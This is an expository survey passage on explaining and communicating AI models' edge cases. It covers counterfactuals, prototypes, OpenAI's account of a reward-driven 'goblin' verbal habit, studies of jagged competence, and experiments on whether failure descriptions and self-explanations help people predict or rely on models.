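Saliency methods, which Boggust and colleagues used on photographs, belong to a wider family called feature-attribution methods. LIME, one of the best known, makes many random changes to an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula that gives each feature a weight. Some of the practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed complained that LIME's explanations were unstable. One cause is that each run uses different random changes, so LIME might rank "Ingrid" first in one run and "river" first in the next for the same model and message.

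*Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) lists poor robustness among the known limitations of explanation methods. This is a particular problem when a tester compares explanations of an edge case before and after a model update, because a change in the explanation may come from the method alone.

A counterfactual is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the changed input and see whether the output changes. LIME's weights can still help in choosing which words to change first.

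### Explaining many cases with one change

A separate counterfactual for every case can hide what the cases have in common. Warren and Keane developed group counterfactuals after dairy farmers tried a program that predicts udder infections. The farmers often saw several similar cows that the program predicted would fall ill. With ordinary counterfactuals, one cow might be classed as healthy if its white blood cell count were 19, and another if its count were 74. A group counterfactual gives the same figure, such as 54, for every cow, which makes the pattern easier to see.

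Their program takes five similar inputs with the same output and works in four steps:

1. It finds a counterfactual for each input separately and notes which features change most often.
2. It takes values for those features from real examples that have the other output.
3. It substitutes each set of values into all five inputs.
4. It keeps the set that changes the output for the most inputs.

In the main example, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The explanation is that the model would have classified Tom, Mary and Joe as high earners if they had each worked 50 hours a week, instead of 43, 40 and 22.

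Warren and Keane tested these explanations on 207 people, who guessed the model's predictions for 40 individuals and saw an explanation after each guess. The participants then predicted its output for 40 new individuals without help. They were right 81.6% of the time after single counterfactuals, 83.9% after group counterfactuals, and 83.2% after group counterfactuals with a hint that the people were similar. These differences were not statistically significant. Warren and Keane did find a significant upward trend across the conditions in the order they had predicted, which put the hint last, even though accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it. Participants were already right about 80% of the time while learning, which left little room for improvement.

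The study used only correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether group counterfactuals help people understand a failing slice. They could help test whether the failures in a slice share a cause. If a single small change restores the expected output for nearly all of the slice's members, a common cause is plausible, but if it works for only a few, the failures may have different causes. The change has to be small because a large enough one would alter almost any output.

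Cheng and colleagues use counterfactuals to test rules about a slice. One such rule is that a body mass index below 30 almost guarantees that a model will predict "no diabetes", whatever the patient's other measurements. To test the rule, their program keeps the index below 30 and searches for changes to the other measurements that would reverse the prediction. If it finds realistic changes, the rule is too simple.

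People may also read more into a counterfactual than it justifies. Lowering a cow's white blood cell count would change the program's prediction, but it wouldn't necessarily cure the cow. Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 people in total. In the first, counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions changed people's beliefs about cause and effect in the real world. The change was unjustified, because most such systems learn only which things tend to occur together.

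#### Typical examples and the cases they miss

Another way to explain a large set of inputs is to show a few well-chosen examples. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, choose two kinds. Prototypes are typical examples that together resemble the whole set as closely as possible. Criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly. To find criticisms, a program calculates for each input

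average similarity to all the data − average similarity to the prototypes

and looks for values far from zero. Suppose a set has 45 photographs taken by day, 45 at night and 10 in snow, and suppose for simplicity that similarity is 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With one daytime and one night-time prototype, a daytime photograph scores 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, as does one taken at night. A photograph in snow scores 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, so the program picks it as a criticism. Someone who saw only the prototypes wouldn't know that the set contained snow.

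The calculation doesn't use the model's output or people's expectations, so a criticism is closer to an outlier than to an edge case. A model may handle every snowy photograph as people expect. A tester can use the same format to show typical inputs that the model handles as expected next to edge cases that would otherwise surprise the reader.

### Tracing a habit back to training

The methods described so far identify what in the input triggers a behaviour. Explaining why the model learned to respond that way usually requires access to its training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually full account of such an investigation. It followed days of public speculation, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

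After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. A single "goblin" in a metaphor is harmless, and the company was not especially alarmed at first.

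The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response therefore had, on average, nearly 80 times as many mentions as any other response:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

During training, a model receives higher rewards for some outputs than for others. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned them. This comparison is contrastive in Lipton's sense because it keeps the task the same, so the creature words stand out as a difference between the outputs.

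The reward explained the habit in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked the habit during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion in both. The company concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to those without them. It added that the habit could reinforce itself, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples for later stages. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

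OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training by then and still tended to mention goblins, so the company added an instruction against doing so in Codex, its programming tool.

There is strong evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but the evidence that it caused them to spread is more circumstantial, because two rates that rise together may have a common cause. Training two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, would test this more directly but would be expensive. Outsiders could have discovered that the Nerdy setting produced more goblins, but they couldn't have examined the rewards.

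#### An imperfectly learned intermediate step

Researchers can run more direct tests on models small enough to train many times. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies networks with about 40,000 adjustable numbers, on a task where the correct answer and the steps towards it are known exactly. "Jagged competence" means a low average error combined with failures on particular inputs.

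In each round, the network sees four weights, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less is low, 24 or more is high, and anything between is neutral. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it alone. The network has to predict the next round's category:

| Switch | Chance of low | Chance of neutral | Chance of high |
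|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To do this well, the network has to identify the category of slot 1 and store information about the switch. It had no instruction to calculate totals.

On typical sequences, the networks' predictions were almost perfect. On sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test their memory, the largest error was about 0.25, where error is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The two rows of the table differ by exactly 0.25 on this measure, so a network that had the switch in the wrong position would make an error of that size.

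Tsiokos then trained a simple classifier to read the totals from the networks' internal activity. It recovered the total for slot 1 on 97% to 98% of boards, but the totals for the unused slots on only 5% to 10%, a lower rate than before the networks were trained. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misclassified boards had a slot 1 total within one unit of the cutoffs at 12 and 24, though less than 4% of all boards do. The networks had learned the intermediate step well enough for most inputs, but not for those where a small mistake changes the answer.

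To find out whether the intermediate step causes the errors, Tsiokos changed it:

- Some networks had also learned to output the totals, but their predictions didn't use that output. Feeding it into the prediction reduced misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
- Supplying the exact totals left at most two misread boards when each possible total had its own input. When the same totals arrived as ordinary numbers, between 10 and 317 boards remained.
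- Teaching a network to output totals without connecting them to the prediction didn't help. Those networks misread 473 to 815 boards, compared with 58 to 328 for networks trained only to predict.

Gans attributes uneven performance to gaps in a model's knowledge. These results add to that account, because networks with the same training data made very different numbers of errors depending on how a known quantity reached the prediction.

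The imperfect step explains only part of the problem. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences on which the networks' errors exceeded a set limit. Of these, 20 involved a misread board, three seemed to involve faulty memory, and 19 remained unexplained. Some networks with exact totals also failed at least one of the tests for reliable prediction. Each condition had only three networks, and nobody has shown that large language models fail for the same reason. For most tasks that large language models perform, researchers don't know which intermediate steps to look for.

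### Showing ordinary cases beside the odd ones

Explanations built on selected oddities can give a false picture of how a model normally behaves. A reader who sees twenty strange replies may conclude that the model usually replies strangely. The reader may also misjudge what causes the model's behavior. If messages in German signed "Emma" nearly always receive German replies, then the language of the message normally determines the language of the reply, and the name only sometimes overrides it. Someone who saw only the Ingrid case might instead infer that the chatbot chooses its language by the sender's name.

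This mistake is especially easy to make with contrastive explanations, because they leave out everything the fact and the foil have in common. Explaining why the chatbot wrote in Norwegian rather than English does not explain how it chose three suitable birds. Even a hundred such explanations might not explain how the system works, which is what some of Riveiro and Thill's participants wanted to know.

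The usual reply is to show ordinary cases beside the odd ones, and practitioners seem to work that way when they can. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, watched eight practitioners use a prototype set of diagnostic tools. All eight established how the model normally performed before investigating its failures, and they used comparisons to test their ideas. Beekman also found that practitioners often lacked guidance on how to interpret the output of explanation methods, so giving them more of it may not help.

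The ordinary case nearest to the odd one, such as the message signed "Emma", helps to isolate the cause. A random sample of normal inputs shows what the model usually does and whether the proposed explanation holds there too. Neither shows how common the odd behaviour is. If a tester presents twenty edge cases and twenty ordinary ones, half of the examples are odd, even if the behaviour occurs in 1% of real conversations. The tester has to state the rate separately, or say that it is unknown if nobody has measured it on real use.

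## Whether knowing the edge cases helps people use a model

A developer who has found, checked and explained an edge case can warn users about it. Users might then predict the model's behaviour better, rely on it more selectively, or make better decisions with its help. Gaining one of these benefits doesn't guarantee the others. For example, someone who knows that a bird identification app confuses two kinds of woodpecker can predict its mistakes, but can't correct them unless they can tell the birds apart.

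When there are only two options, reliance determines the quality of the decisions:

joint accuracy = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *g*)

Here *a* is how often the model is right, *f* is how often the person follows it when it is right, and *g* is how often they follow it when it is wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, and a person follows 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, joint accuracy is 0.72 + 0.08 = 80%, the same as if the person always followed the model. If a warning reduces *g* to 40% and leaves *f* unchanged, joint accuracy rises to 84%.

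People often find it hard to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to each of 122 low-confidence questions. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

A warning can reduce one kind of mistake, such as following wrong advice, and increase another, such as ignoring good advice, so researchers measure them separately. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, defines over-reliance as following a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. The reviewers gained more from adopting correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, reports that people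 missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, which misled them on 1.7%.

### Short descriptions of where a model fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions" in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. These are short statements of how a model performs on a subset of inputs, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

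They recruited 225 online workers, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw descriptions of two slices on which the AI did badly. The researchers told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate. In fact they had prepared its answers themselves, so that each participant saw the same number of errors in 30 items:

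- 19 of 20 ordinary items were right.
- Two of five items from one weak slice were right.
- One of five items from the other weak slice was right.

| Task | Weak slices | Accuracy with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real hotel reviews from fake ones | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than people alone, lower than the AI alone |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference between conditions |
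| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than people alone and the AI alone |

Descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI on only one of the six weak slices, the woodpeckers. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than participants who had no AI, and adding the descriptions prevented this. On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate by themselves and noticed the AI's errors without the descriptions.

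In the hotel review task, people could know about a failure without using that knowledge. There were only two possible labels, so anyone who read that the AI was right 20% of the time could have chosen the opposite label. A participant who reversed the AI on every review with a description and followed it on the rest would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants with descriptions scored lower on average than the AI alone, which got 22 right, or 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Descriptions might work better if they also included instructions on what to do.

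The researchers concluded that descriptions helped mainly by making people rely more on the AI for ordinary items. If the AI's errors seem confined to a few known groups of items, its other answers look safer. The evidence for this is weaker than for the woodpeckers. In all three tasks, participants with the AI did better on ordinary items than those without it, but the study reports no significant difference between participants who saw descriptions and those who saw only the AI's answers. Descriptions also didn't significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the AI's answers alone. With 25 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

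Descriptions did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so asking users whether a warning helped is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

A larger experiment gave people similar information for every case. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases.

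| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two results were significantly better than no help. The comparison suggests that people benefit more from knowing where a model is weak than from knowing its average accuracy. But a confidence score, which doesn't require a search for weak slices, did at least as well as the accuracy on similar people.

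The displayed accuracy or confidence figures could also mislead. The researchers chose four of the AI's eight errors from cases where the figure was high. Participants who saw the figures followed the AI on those errors more often than people who saw only its answers, and less often on errors where the figure was low. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between conditions.

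### Lessons on when to use a model

A slice with many errors needs no warning if people already ignore the model there. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore search for slices on which people rely on a model too much or too little. Their program, IntegrAI, needs the correct answers, the model's answers, people's answers without help, and a record of when people chose to use the model. For each candidate slice it calculates

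gain = sum over inputs of (loss under people's current habit − loss if they follow the advice)

where the advice is either to use the model or to ignore it. Suppose people ignore the model on 100 blurred photographs and get 65 right, while the model gets 85 right. Advice to use it would prevent 20 errors, so the gain is 20.

The program searches an embedding space for slices, as Domino does. Each slice must be neither too small nor too large, and the same action must be best for most of its inputs. A language model then describes the slice from examples inside and outside it. The program finds inputs that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises the description. In one case, it revised a description of highways at night to add that the roads had little traffic.

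Users learn the slices in short lessons before they start work. In each lesson, a user:

1. answers an example and sees whether they and the AI were right;
2. reads a description of the slice, with advice and the accuracy of people and the AI on it;
3. looks through more examples.

Afterwards, the user repeats the lessons whose example they got wrong. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people had to describe the slices themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better.

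Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, which had about 50 people per condition, participants had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also received advice during the task whenever an input fell into one of the slices.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
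|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and advice during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with working with the AI without lessons. This was the only significant improvement over working without lessons. People also pressed the button to use the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, up from 16.5% without lessons. Everyone had already read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, so the lessons helped more than a list of strengths and weaknesses alone.

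The improvement doesn't show that IntegrAI's slices were better than others. A shorter form of training with slices from Domino produced 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each result.

The lessons made no difference to how people did on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than people, and the explanation that came with each answer sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to doubt it. Lessons can help most when people and the model are good at different things and people don't yet know what the model is better at.

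### Predicting the answer to a changed question

The experiments so far measured people's decisions. Counterfactual simulatability instead measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior. A person sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it correctly says that they can't, the explanation has still misled the reader about the model. The researchers score explanations on two measures:

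- Precision is the share of changed questions on which the model's answer matches what people infer from the explanation. Questions that the explanation doesn't settle are left out.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation does settle, so it is higher for explanations that apply to more varied questions.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers, and it didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly wouldn't be.

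Precision doesn't show how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) therefore had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers before and after seeing its explanations. The researchers changed each of 50 yes/no questions in seven ways, for instance by replacing a key word or adding a fact. The volunteers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

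The explanations made people much more confident (the average rose from 3.21 to 4.38), but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 15 more correct guesses, which could be due to chance.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also determined the answer to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led people to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's next answer. A participant took the comparison to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to an incorrect one.

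#### Models as stand-ins for people

Explanations helped language models much more than they helped these volunteers. When Hong and Roth used two models as predictors, explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker model's by 31. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so experiments with model predictors are weak evidence about people.

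This limits what follows from the largest recent study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as predictors. They measured

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations eliminate, after subtracting any they introduce. It ranged from 11% to 37%. By the same formula, the gain for Hong and Roth's volunteers was 0.020 ÷ 0.386, or about 5%, though on different questions.

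Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Information about the question can also improve predictions of a model's answers, even when it reveals little about the model. In reading-comprehension tests, Hong and Roth found in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) that a model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 18 to 24 points. But Llama 3's reasoning, which improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18 points.

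The most relevant test for edge cases starts from behaviour that is already unexpected. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds such behaviour in replies to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

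The researchers then asked other language models to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity didn't improve these predictions. Their descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. A developer who has tested an edit can tell users whether the feature affects the behaviour, but the researchers didn't test whether this would improve people's predictions.

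### Outdated warnings and striking failures

A warning can become harmful when the model is updated. Suppose a user has learned to reverse a model's verdict on reviews with many exclamation marks, because the model is right on only 20% of them. If an update raises its accuracy on those reviews to 90%, a user who keeps reversing its verdicts will be right only 10% of the time. An update can also introduce failures that no existing warning covers, as when newer Claude models began adding invented fields to their edit requests.

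Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each update. Participants who saw descriptions improved during the bird and review tasks, which suggests that users could adapt quickly. But the AI in those tasks never changed, so the study didn't test whether people can unlearn an old warning. The developer would also have to measure each slice again after every update.

A memorable edge case may also lower trust in the model on unrelated tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people who see an AI fail at something easy can make poor choices about whether to use it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people underestimated detectors that missed objects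 in easy-looking images.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the warning reduces *g* from 60% to 40% but also makes the person follow only 75% of the model's right answers. Joint accuracy then falls from 80% to 72%, although the person catches more of the model's errors.

The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives less cause for concern, because easy errors had no clear extra effect. Further analysis suggested that easy errors might have more effect on people who seldom read or watch anything about AI. Anthis and colleagues point out that people readily rely on calculators, whose abilities are nothing like a person's, because they know what calculators can do. A warning that also describes where the model works well may therefore do less damage than a striking failure shown alone.

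### How far the results apply

Most of these experiments used yes/no questions or a short list of labels. In open-ended tasks, even a good explanation can't identify a single expected output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording. Researchers therefore have to decide which features of the output a prediction must get right.

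Participants in the experiments also met failures far more often than users normally would. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, the weak slices made up a third of the items and contained seven of the AI's eight errors. If the same slices made up 2% of a user's work, correcting every error in them would raise overall accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Users would also have more time between cases to forget the warning. But overall accuracy counts all errors equally, and a warning that prevents one missed critical patient could be worth giving even if overall accuracy doesn't visibly change.
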